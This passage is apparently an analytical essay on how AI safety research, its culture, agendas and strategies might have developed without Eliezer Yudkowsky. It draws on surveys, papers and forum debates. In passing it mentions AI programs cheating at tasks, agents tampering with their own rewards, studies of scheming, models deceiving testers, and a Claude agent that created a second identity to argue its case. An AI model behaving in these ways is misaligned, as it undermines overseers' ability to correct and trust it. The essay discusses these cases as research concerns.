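| No effect | 0 |
| Slightly hindered me | −1 |
| Hindered me | −3 |
| Hindered me a lot | −10 |

Someone who chose both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for the same book gave it the average, (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point. Staff also multiplied each respondent's points by a weight based on a rough guess at how valuable that person's career would be.

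Yudkowsky's works were in the top group, which scored well on most of the measures. That group also included Bostrom's works and his institute, the works of the philosopher Peter Singer, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups. LessWrong, OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, were in a second group that scored well on only some measures. No single influence received more than 10% of the points. The best on the list scored only about forty times as high as the worst. Before the survey, Rose and a colleague had thought that a few recruiting efforts might be over a hundred times as important as the rest.

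Yudkowsky's own entry understates his part, because Open Philanthropy asked people to count his essays separately from LessWrong, the site he started. Some of the workshops were joint projects with MIRI. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure, so readers cannot add up the scores for everything he helped create.

Rose classed ten of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. On average, respondents more often felt negatively about these and more often said they had done harm, although some rationalist organisations and works scored very well. Reports of harm were rare for nearly everything on the list. But the respondents were people who had stayed. Anyone the rationalists had driven away completely would not have received an invitation, so the survey can't measure how many such people there were.

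The survey is also weak evidence about the field's early years. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018, when AI safety already had several employers and substantial funding. Yudkowsky's share of the influence was presumably larger in 2009, when people had few other ways to hear about the subject. The respondents worked on longtermist causes in general, including preventing engineered pandemics, where Yudkowsky's essays may have mattered less than in AI safety.

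Some people's answers also changed when they saw a list of options. In a sample of 50, about a fifth first named one organisation, work or meeting place among the most important things in their lives, then ranked a different one from the list above it. They also knew that a major funder would read their answers with their names attached.

### Why credit is not the same as effect

Recruits can tell us that Yudkowsky's essays helped them a lot, but to measure his effect we also need to know what they would have done without the essays. Suppose that 100 researchers credit an author with bringing them into the field. Without the author, 50 of them would have joined at about the same time by another route, 25 would have joined five years later, and 25 would never have joined. Suppose the author also deterred 15 people who would otherwise have joined. Without the author, the field would have had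 50 − 15 = 35 fewer researchers at first, and 25 − 15 = 10 fewer after five years.

Yudkowsky's share of the credit can also understate his influence. If someone needed both his essays and a friendly student group to join the field, the field would have lost that person without either one, yet the two would share the credit. Some of the people who ran the student groups had also read Yudkowsky. His share of the points could be below 10% even if the field would have lost far more than 10% of its recruits without him.

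The survey contains a little direct evidence of other routes. Thirteen respondents (6%) mentioned coming across two parts of the movement separately. Some had found LessWrong and GiveWell and only later learned that they were connected. The survey didn't ask about this, so the real number is probably higher. Most of these people would probably have joined even if one of the two parts had not existed. Others came in through *Wait But Why*, a popular blog whose post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil.

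More recently, AI itself has drawn many people into the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years. Yudkowsky had written his main essays more than a decade earlier, so they cannot explain the timing of this growth. But the article also notes that many of today's most prominent researchers say they joined because of his essays and his Harry Potter story. His influence was probably strongest on people who arrived early and went on to train or hire the rest.

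In the narrow scenario, where only Yudkowsky is missing, a reasonable guess is that the field would have had about half as many paid researchers in 2012, when the Singularity Institute was one of two major employers. By 2020 it might have had 25% to 50% fewer, mainly because organisations such as Jaan Tallinn's would have started later. By 2026 the gap would be much smaller.

Some of the people missing from the field without Yudkowsky would have had ordinary backgrounds. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that its members had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Russell and Bostrom would have recruited from the same departments. The books she named as the community's shared reading were by Bostrom and two other Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William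 MacAskill.

Members' ages and qualifications would have differed more. Half of Open Philanthropy's respondents had first come across these ideas by age 20, and 9% by 16. Schoolchildren can find a blog or a Harry Potter story, whereas people mostly come across a research group like Russell's when they are choosing a doctorate. A field that began in universities would have had fewer teenagers, fewer people without degrees, and more people who had already learned how another subject checks its results.

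### The culture of the forums

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the people who did join produce and spread their ideas. It describes them as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and covers four of their activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

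Their introduction describes an imaginary but typical recruit. A computer science student who cares about ethics joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends free time reading safety papers on the same forums. One community has now provided much of the student's reading, social life and career plan. This produces committed researchers, but someone who stops believing the arguments may also lose friends and a career plan. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she kept meeting people in effective altruist clothing who said they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

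Ahmed, a critic of the field, considers its central fear speculative and thinks it distracts politicians from present harms, so she is hardly a neutral judge of its claims. But people inside the field describe its habits in much the same way.

One habit is to publish on a forum first and in a journal later or never. LessWrong and a more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, host quick and detailed discussions that anyone can read. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, collected other reasons for the habit from researchers outside universities. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

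Outsiders can miss a lot as a result. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of safety research, covered only peer-reviewed work and so left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which it describes as central platforms for parts of the field. The separation has shrunk, though. Roytburg and Miller counted thousands of safety papers at ordinary conferences between 2020 and 2025.

Members also state their beliefs as probabilities. Many can give a figure for "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the habit has spread. According to Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at one of his meetings on AI for theirs. Two people who say 10% and 90% know how far apart they are, and after many forecasts others can check who was more accurate, though nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. Some effective altruists complain that colleagues put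 invented numbers into a simple model and present the result as research, which makes a guess look more rigorous than it is.

The field's private vocabulary has similar advantages and drawbacks. LessWrong readers know that "foom" means an AI improving itself very rapidly, and new ideas can spread quickly among people who share such terms. But sharing them also makes it easier to overlook work that uses different words. Language-processing researchers have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the main academic conferences and "reinvent" existing methods.

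People in the field rely heavily on personal trust. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer has to gain "significant trust" from its members; working in alignment is not enough. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date or used to work with the people whose research they judge. The funders belong to the same small circle. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024.

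Trust of this kind saves time but weakens criticism. A group of researchers warned in 2025 that studies of scheming, in which an AI hides its aims, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language fifty years earlier. A small group of authors who often write together and all expect dangerous AI soon may be too quick to see scheming in a model's behaviour. The publication Transformer takes the warning seriously even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

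Yudkowsky is responsible for only part of this culture. He started LessWrong, and his essays encouraged readers to put numbers on their beliefs. But most machine-learning researchers now post their papers online before review because the subject moves so fast, and Bostrom's institute put little weight on journals. Without Yudkowsky, fewer people in the field would probably have shared houses, but the field would probably still have moved away from slow publication.

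### Two other cultures

The table compares the forums with the cultures that university researchers or engineers might have created.

| | Forums | Universities | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people get in | Impressive posts and personal contacts | Degrees and published papers | Jobs building or testing systems |
| What convinces others | A careful argument | Results that survive review by strangers | Tests, agreed standards and records of past accidents |
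| Speed | Hours or days | Months or years | Slow before approval, urgent after an accident |
| What it tends to miss | Mistakes that the whole group shares | Questions that reviewers find disreputable | Failures that nobody has seen before |

A university culture would have made it easier for academics to join. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe", much as Russell had found in 2014. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Without the rationalists, academics would have had less reason to be suspicious. Outside reviewers might also have noticed sooner when someone repeated old work.

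However, peer review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Reviewing technical papers is hard and unpaid, and some reviewers now hand the work to ChatGPT, which a leading machine-learning conference has condemned. Reviewers can also discourage unwelcome subjects. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing the paper by Ahmed and colleagues, told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had in effect advised several of the issue's contributors not to write about power in the AI industry. If academics found it hard to publish criticism of companies, they would have found it even harder in 2005 to publish a warning that AI might kill everyone. Hadfield-Menell faced a milder version of this problem even in 2015.

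Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants offer a different model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contrasts their standards with those of AI researchers, who may be delighted with a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so they can't demonstrate this through test flights alone. They have to show how each kind of failure could happen and why it almost certainly won't. Engineers call this structured argument, together with its evidence, a safety case.

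Ordinary testing falls far short of that. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With a million requests a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 daily failures. An engineer from aviation would ask what kinds of failure these might be and whether any could be disastrous.

Navaie also looked for engineering habits in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie alone judged the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Without a similar count for other kinds of AI research, we also can't tell whether the forums are to blame. Still, the result fits a culture that values admitting doubt more than checking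 other people's work.

The methods of aviation would not have transferred easily. Navaie points out that alignment researchers have no long record of accidents to calculate from, that the ways a model can fail are poorly defined, and that a model may behave well because it is being tested. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue with Metcalf, suggested to Hendrix that developers avoid such problems by returning to traditional engineering and building AI for particular tasks, such as diagnosing disease, because people can understand and control such systems more easily. This advice is sensible for a hospital but helps little once companies have decided to build systems that can do almost anything.

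The people who built learning systems would not have acted like aircraft engineers by default. When their programs cheated in the 1990s, they fixed the fault and told the story at conferences. Aviation investigators publish accident reports so that other companies can avoid the same accident. AI developers would have needed regulators, insurers or a bad accident to make them do the same. AI companies already screen what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that most comments from reviewers outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right.

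Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and prefer to include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, people who study biased hiring software belong to the field as much as people who study scheming by AI systems. A field that had started with this definition would have been larger and more varied, but its members would have had less in common.

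### Did rationalism protect the field's reasoning?

In 2026 the pseudonymous LessWrong user evalu argued in *evalu's Shortform* that Yudkowsky and the other early members had made a huge difference by tying AI safety to rationalism. Evalu could easily imagine somebody else taking up the subject in a world without them, but thought its passionate, intelligent supporters would have wasted their efforts by repeating whatever ideas spread most easily, avoiding conflict with allies and being too frightened to think carefully. David Manheim, whose quiet timeline makes a similar point, strongly agreed.

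Another reader mostly agreed, but thought effective altruists and GiveWell had added good habits of their own. GiveWell's staff published their reasoning and explained their doubts. People could have learned these habits without Yudkowsky, since some of Open Philanthropy's respondents found GiveWell without having heard of LessWrong. In the narrow scenario, GiveWell's staff could have brought the habits to AI safety through Holden Karnofsky.

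The same reader suspected that rationalism had mostly attracted people who already cared about reasoning well, and had done less to improve their reasoning. If so, these people would have been just as thoughtful without Yudkowsky. His absence would then have hurt the field only if they had worked on something else, or if they needed one another's company to keep up their standards.

A sceptic replied that subcultures quite often think of themselves as especially virtuous in this way, so members should discount their own impression. Someone answered that some subcultures really have done good, and that most groups with an explicit purpose end up advancing it, which puts the odds at 50% or better. They gave no data for the claim about most groups or for the odds, and neither addresses the sceptic's point about how far members can trust their own opinion of the group. But they were right that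 the way to settle the matter is to look at what the community has done.

One reader worried mainly that Yudkowsky's "cult of personality" had more influence than the emphasis on good reasoning. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives this some support. It argues that people give his views too much weight, and was written by someone inside effective altruism who could not imagine anyone else's post having nearly as much effect as the one in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's death as almost certain. Critics outside the field have noticed his prominence too. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to people who say the writers' company will destroy the world through its work, identifies him as "a central figure" in AI safety, though it finds no single text that unites the field.

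However, people have disagreed with Yudkowsky on his own website for years. Karnofsky published his case against funding the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, and readers of *AGI Ruin* told Yudkowsky that his central complaint was wrong. Most researchers also do work that he thinks will not help, whereas cult members usually follow their leader's plan more closely. The evidence fits a milder kind of influence, in which Yudkowsky can get the whole field to discuss a claim but can't make researchers accept it.

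Other readers thought evalu had accidentally described the real movement. One said the description fit everyone who works for an AI company, tries to align language models, or refuses to ask politicians to stop the race, and in many cases attributed their behavior to bad character rather than bad reasoning. Another said more gently that it fit many effective altruists. Someone replied that this shows only that the movement could have done better, not that the world would have been as well off without it.

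That reply is correct, but evalu's claim remains unproved because there is no second AI safety movement to compare with this one. On the available evidence, the rationalists probably made the field better at arguing in public and admitting uncertainty. They seem to have done much less to get its members to check one another's experiments, a habit that Russell's students or aircraft engineers would have brought.

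## Which research agendas and strategies would have come first

Yudkowsky's institute worried mostly about a single machine that becomes far more intelligent than people. It believed that nobody could correct such a machine if it had the wrong goals, so its makers would have to get them right on the first attempt. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but they can't learn from one that kills everybody, and in 2013 there was no superhuman machine to experiment on. The institute therefore favored mathematical research, because a proof can apply to a machine that nobody has built.

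From 2013, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. If the field had begun in universities or among engineers, it would probably have started with different problems and asked governments for different things.

### How can an agent trust its successor?

In 2013 Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to an AI building an improved version of itself. Suppose the AI acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule and use the same axioms. They showed that ordinary mathematical logic does not let the AI approve the successor, even though doing so would only mean trusting its own way of reasoning.

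The AI can't check each of its successor's actions in advance, because a successor whose every move it could predict would be little improvement. But it can read the successor's program and prove that the successor will take an action only if it has proved the action safe. To approve the successor, the AI must then infer "this action is safe" from "this action has a proof of safety". People make this inference without thinking, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system of arithmetic can accept "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

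To see why, let P be any statement, such as "launching the missiles is safe". Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then P is true". The system can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together with what L states, this gives a proof of P. So if L has a proof, P has a proof.
2. Suppose the system also accepts that P is true if it has a proof. Then if L has a proof, P is true.
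3. That is what L states, so the system has just proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 2, P is true.

This holds for any statement P. An AI that fully trusted its own proofs could prove that any action was safe, and it would have the same problem if it trusted a successor with the same axioms.

The AI can trust a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose the first AI has a basic system of arithmetic and three extra axioms, added one at a time, each stating that the system before its addition is reliable. It can approve a successor with two extra axioms, which can approve one with one, which can approve one with none, and the sequence ends there. Each successor is also worse at mathematics than the one before, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

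Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around the problem, but neither is suitable for a real machine. In one, every agent has to believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction. In the other, an agent trusts its successors for *k* generations but cannot prove that *k* is greater than zero. Mathematicians outside the system can see that *k* may be as large as they like, but it is unclear what the number would mean to the agent.

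*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this problem with the one people face when they build an AI more intelligent than themselves. In both cases, the builder chooses exactly what the successor is like, but the successor is more powerful and the builder can't foresee what it will do. The builder may also not fully understand its own goals. The comparison explains why MIRI cared about the problem, although Löb's theorem is not the main obstacle to trusting an AI.

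### What agent foundations produced

MIRI also used the same theorem in one of its most elegant results. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's code before they choose. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

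Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they might seem likely to wait for each other forever. Their design guarantees that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. If its proofs are reliable, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Some outsiders took up MIRI's questions. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that an AI might limit which parts of its own code it can rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects standard logics of knowledge and belief that economists and philosophers use, and offers two logics that avoid it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves,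 still cites the original paper.

The main objection was that nobody builds AI this way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. It added that an agent must assume some probabilities about its surroundings, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than those assumptions. One contributor to the cooperation result has since written that agent foundations is great fun as mathematics and philosophy but has little to do with aligning the AI people are now developing. A defender of the programme replied that before Newton, physics also looked too messy for simple laws, and that very few people have tried to find such laws for intelligence.

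MIRI moved away from the programme in two steps. In 2017 it put most of its effort into a separate, largely secret project to find a way to build an AI that people could align, without the usual methods of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale until June 2024, when its researchers left MIRI. According to *MIRI updates*, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that the work would yield much before advanced AI arrived.

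MIRI therefore gave up on agent foundations for lack of time, not because anybody had found a mistake in the mathematics. One employee, giving a personal opinion in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still calls the team "a slam dunk at the time". Demski continued to work on how agents can trust their successors. In what appears to be his own reply under his post *Seeking Collaborators*, he says he has lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic methods look strong enough and less suspicious.

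Without Yudkowsky, a little of this theory would still exist. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, who later supervised Shane Legg's doctorate, published a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, and his students would have asked what such an agent might do to its own code or rewards. But a full-time team working on these questions needs a donor who thinks the answers could save the world. There is perhaps a one in five chance that anyone would have funded such a team by 2020.

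### What universities would have studied

University researchers would have preferred problems their colleagues already had methods for. Russell's students would have worked on how machines can learn what people want, as in the off-switch game. Verification specialists would have tried to prove limits on what a program can do, as the AAAI panel, Omohundro and Selman all recommended. Philosophers were already working on machine ethics.

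A good deal of such research exists. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh searched two large academic databases in November 2023 for papers about AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 and added 117 by following citations from eleven influential papers. After discarding those that were off topic or too narrow, they sorted the remaining 383 by the risk each one addressed. The table lists the risks from most to least common.

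| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A program misreads a blurred picture |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a network reached its answer |
| Misspecification | The designers misunderstand what the system is for |
| Lack of control | The system's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot damages something while it learns |
| Adversarial attack | Someone alters a picture to fool the program |
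| Changing conditions | The world no longer resembles the training data |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent tampers with its own reward or code |

The last group includes the papers on existential risk. Most of the others deal with faults that an engineer could have encountered without reading Bostrom or Yudkowsky. About a tenth of the papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments, while the largest group reported building and testing methods for existing systems. The number of papers has grown since 2016, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute partly to the spread of neural networks.

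The count is good evidence that universities would have produced plenty of research on reliable AI by themselves. It is weaker evidence about what AI safety is, because a search for "robust" finds many papers on coping with noisy data, some by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. The eleven starting papers also included Russell's and Amodei's, so the sample isn't independent of the early movement.

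### What safety engineers would have studied

Safety engineers in aviation, chemical plants and medical equipment would have begun by studying accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known advocate of system safety, which treats an accident as a failure to control a whole system, including its operators and managers. Her approach is useful for software, which can cause a disaster without breaking. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 even though every part apparently worked as its designers intended. The most likely explanation is that the legs shook as they unfolded, and the software treated the sensors' signals as a landing and switched off the engines some 40 metres above the ground.

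In Leveson's form of hazard analysis, engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, they ask four questions, which the table applies to an AI agent that installs software updates in a hospital.

| How can the command cause harm? | Example |
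|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | It leaves open a flaw that attackers are using |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | It restarts the patient records during an operation |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It updates the backup before checking that the main system works |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | It halts halfway and leaves the records unreadable |

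Finally, they look for reasons each of these might happen. The agent's developers may have rewarded speed, or the supervisor's screen may show an update as finished when it isn't. Both would count as hazards even if the agent had no goals of its own. An engineering field would also have collected reports of near misses, as American aviation has done since 1976, and pressed for common standards.

Such a field would have been well prepared for careless automation but less prepared for an agent that works against its supervisors. The analysis assumes that engineers know who controls what. The Claude agent that Christiano described in Toronto created a second identity to argue its case, adding a participant that nobody's diagram would have included. Engineers could update the diagram after the first such case, but they would be unlikely to anticipate it.

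These methods reached AI late. Roel Dobbe and Shalaleh Rismani applied system safety to AI in 2022 and 2023. Aircraft designers use structured arguments called safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews attempts to write them for AI and looks for patterns that other developers could reuse. Someone could have started this work ten years earlier on the learning systems of the time, and if engineers had been in charge, somebody probably would have.

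### Would safety and ethics have stayed apart?

In the actual field, people who study loss of control over AI have worked mostly apart from those who study bias and other present harms. The best measurements come from a network study by Roytburg and Miller. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Only 609 of the remaining papers, or 9.5%, used terms from both lists.

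Their main finding was that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, but the share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, the two lower percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, so the calculation evidently leaves out everyone whose papers contain both kinds of term. Specialists do favour their own field, since choosing partners at random would put the share at about 50%, but people who use both kinds of term make up 51% of the authors with at least two papers.

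Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect the two sides. Of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, 88.1% pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so it mostly reflects how research networks work. The divide is real but less extreme than the 88.1% figure suggests, since 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

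Part of it comes from the movement around Yudkowsky. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recount in *Studying People to Study AI* that critics blamed safety's ties to rationalism and effective altruism for shutting out people with other views, and that the field broadened partly in response. A field led by Russell might have given these critics less to object to. CHAI (2020), a progress report from his centre at Berkeley, treats control as an existing problem, because programs choose what half the world's population sees on social media and search engines. This argument links a present harm to the loss of control without mentioning superintelligence.

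Other causes of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics would have remained without Yudkowsky. Ethics researchers became prominent because AI systems were already hurting identifiable people, and some would have resented money going to a future danger whoever warned about it. Many engineers find it hard to turn a call for justice into a change to a program. Computer scientists and social scientists would also have disagreed about evidence. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Researchers with technical backgrounds tended to place less value on research with human subjects and worked less often with other disciplines. Most of the sample came through one conference that brings the two fields together, so the survey probably understates the gap.

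Some rivalry between safety and ethics therefore seems likely whoever founded the field. If Russell or safety engineers had led it, the two groups would probably have shared more conferences and funders, and fewer of their members would have treated each other as opponents.

### Which strategies needed Yudkowsky's circle?

People worried about AI have tried to influence its development in several ways, and each depended on Yudkowsky's circle to a different degree.

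| Strategy | Early supporters | Need for Yudkowsky's circle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting companies that care about safety | The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | Large |
| Persuading donors in private | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tallinn | Large until about 2015 |
| Calling publicly for a halt | Bill Joy in 2000; Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute in 2023 | Small for a pause, larger for a worldwide ban |
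| Product safety law | The European Commission | Small, except for rules on the most powerful models |

Founding a business that starts a dangerous race in order to win it safely makes sense mainly to people who believe that somebody will soon build a superintelligence and that who builds it first matters most. University researchers would have had less reason to think of it, as would safety engineers, who usually work for an existing company, a regulator or an insurer.

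The strategy has had mixed results. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained. Jan Leike, who had led a team trying to solve alignment in four years, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *What just happened?* that practical alignment research helped the three leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of present mistakes, which includes trusting Anthropic as people once trusted OpenAI.

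Persuading donors in private depended at first on Yudkowsky's circle, since Thiel and Tallinn came to the subject through him. But donors soon formed their own views about what to fund. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. An Open Philanthropy staff member explained that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers and so would not attract many new people. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, was by then already funding much the same research that a university-led field would have chosen.

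The call for a halt came late even at MIRI. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI put policy ahead of research in 2023 because it had lost hope of a technical solution in time and found the public more receptive than expected. He credited Hinton's and Bengio's statements with much of the change in opinion. MIRI wants an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people or, failing that, the legal and technical means to stop it later. Bourgon thought these efforts were "very unlikely to save us" but better than every other plan. A colleague disagreed in a note to the post, preferring research that would help regulators write safety standards.

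MIRI's demand for an indefinite worldwide ban follows from its original view of the problem. If the first serious mistake is fatal and nobody knows how to avoid it, the only safe choice is not to build the machine. Engineers who expect to learn from smaller accidents would ask for something narrower. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, regulators grounded that model in 2019 and let other models keep flying. Without Yudkowsky, Hinton and Bengio might still have supported a pause, but fewer people would have argued for an indefinite worldwide ban, and they would have had less practice defending it.

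Product safety law depended least on Yudkowsky's circle. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and modelled it on existing rules for goods such as toys and medical devices. The first draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that pressed for such rules, so the movement affected how the law treats the most powerful systems.

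California's 2024 bill SB 1047 shows the movement's influence more clearly. It applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it required testing before release and monitoring afterwards. A rule based on computing power makes sense if one fears what a model might be able to do in general. An ordinary product regulator would have started from what people use the model for. The governor vetoed the bill. At a summit hosted by Korea and Britain that May, sixteen companies had voluntarily promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable.

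Product law also usually applies only when a company offers something for sale, but an AI could escape human control while its developer is still testing it or using it for research. Yudkowsky's followers would notice this gap sooner than most regulators. A field founded by product safety engineers might have taken years to extend its rules to the laboratory.

### Missing the danger, or solving it sooner

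The argument that a different field would have missed the risk of losing control of AI rests on what its likely founders did. Most members of the AAAI panel doubted the danger, and Bengio read Russell's book but did not change his work. When programs cheated at their tasks, engineers fixed them one at a time. Among the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected, the smallest group included work on agents that tamper with their own rewards and machines that might threaten humanity.

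Still, the likely founders would all have known something about the risk of losing control of AI. Wiener described the problem in *Science*, and Russell raised it in a textbook that hundreds of universities used. Academics and engineers would more likely have given it a low priority than never thought of it, and they would have taken it up once models began to deceive their testers.

The Chinese case can't show how AI safety would have developed without Yudkowsky and the early movement, because Chinese researchers who worry about losing control of AI may have got the idea from the West. By 2020 Chinese readers could buy translations of both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai was also among the industry reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired.

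The opposite case is that other founders would have found solutions sooner. Some current methods grew out of academic research. RLHF, for example, builds on earlier university work, although safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind turned it into the method developers use today. MIRI spent years on logic while AI advanced through neural networks, and when its secret project failed, few outsiders could learn from the details. Researchers with more standing might also have recruited experts whom Yudkowsky's circle put off. Language models, the systems that finally arrived, suit their approach because people can test them, find faults and retrain them. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, argues that some earlier worries do not apply to language models and estimates that alignment work is perhaps 10% to 20% complete, though its author doubts that the field will finish before superintelligence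 arrives.

Other founders could hardly have found these solutions before 2012, when there were few powerful learning systems to study. Their advantage would have come mostly between about 2013 and 2020, when the field's small budget could have gone to experiments, standards and accident reports from the start. They might have advanced work on reliability by two or three years. They might also have sped up AI development, as Ngo accuses the real field of doing, because methods that make a model more dependable also make it easier to sell.

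Without Yudkowsky, researchers would probably have been several years behind on loss of control, because they would have had less reason to doubt a model that passed its tests.
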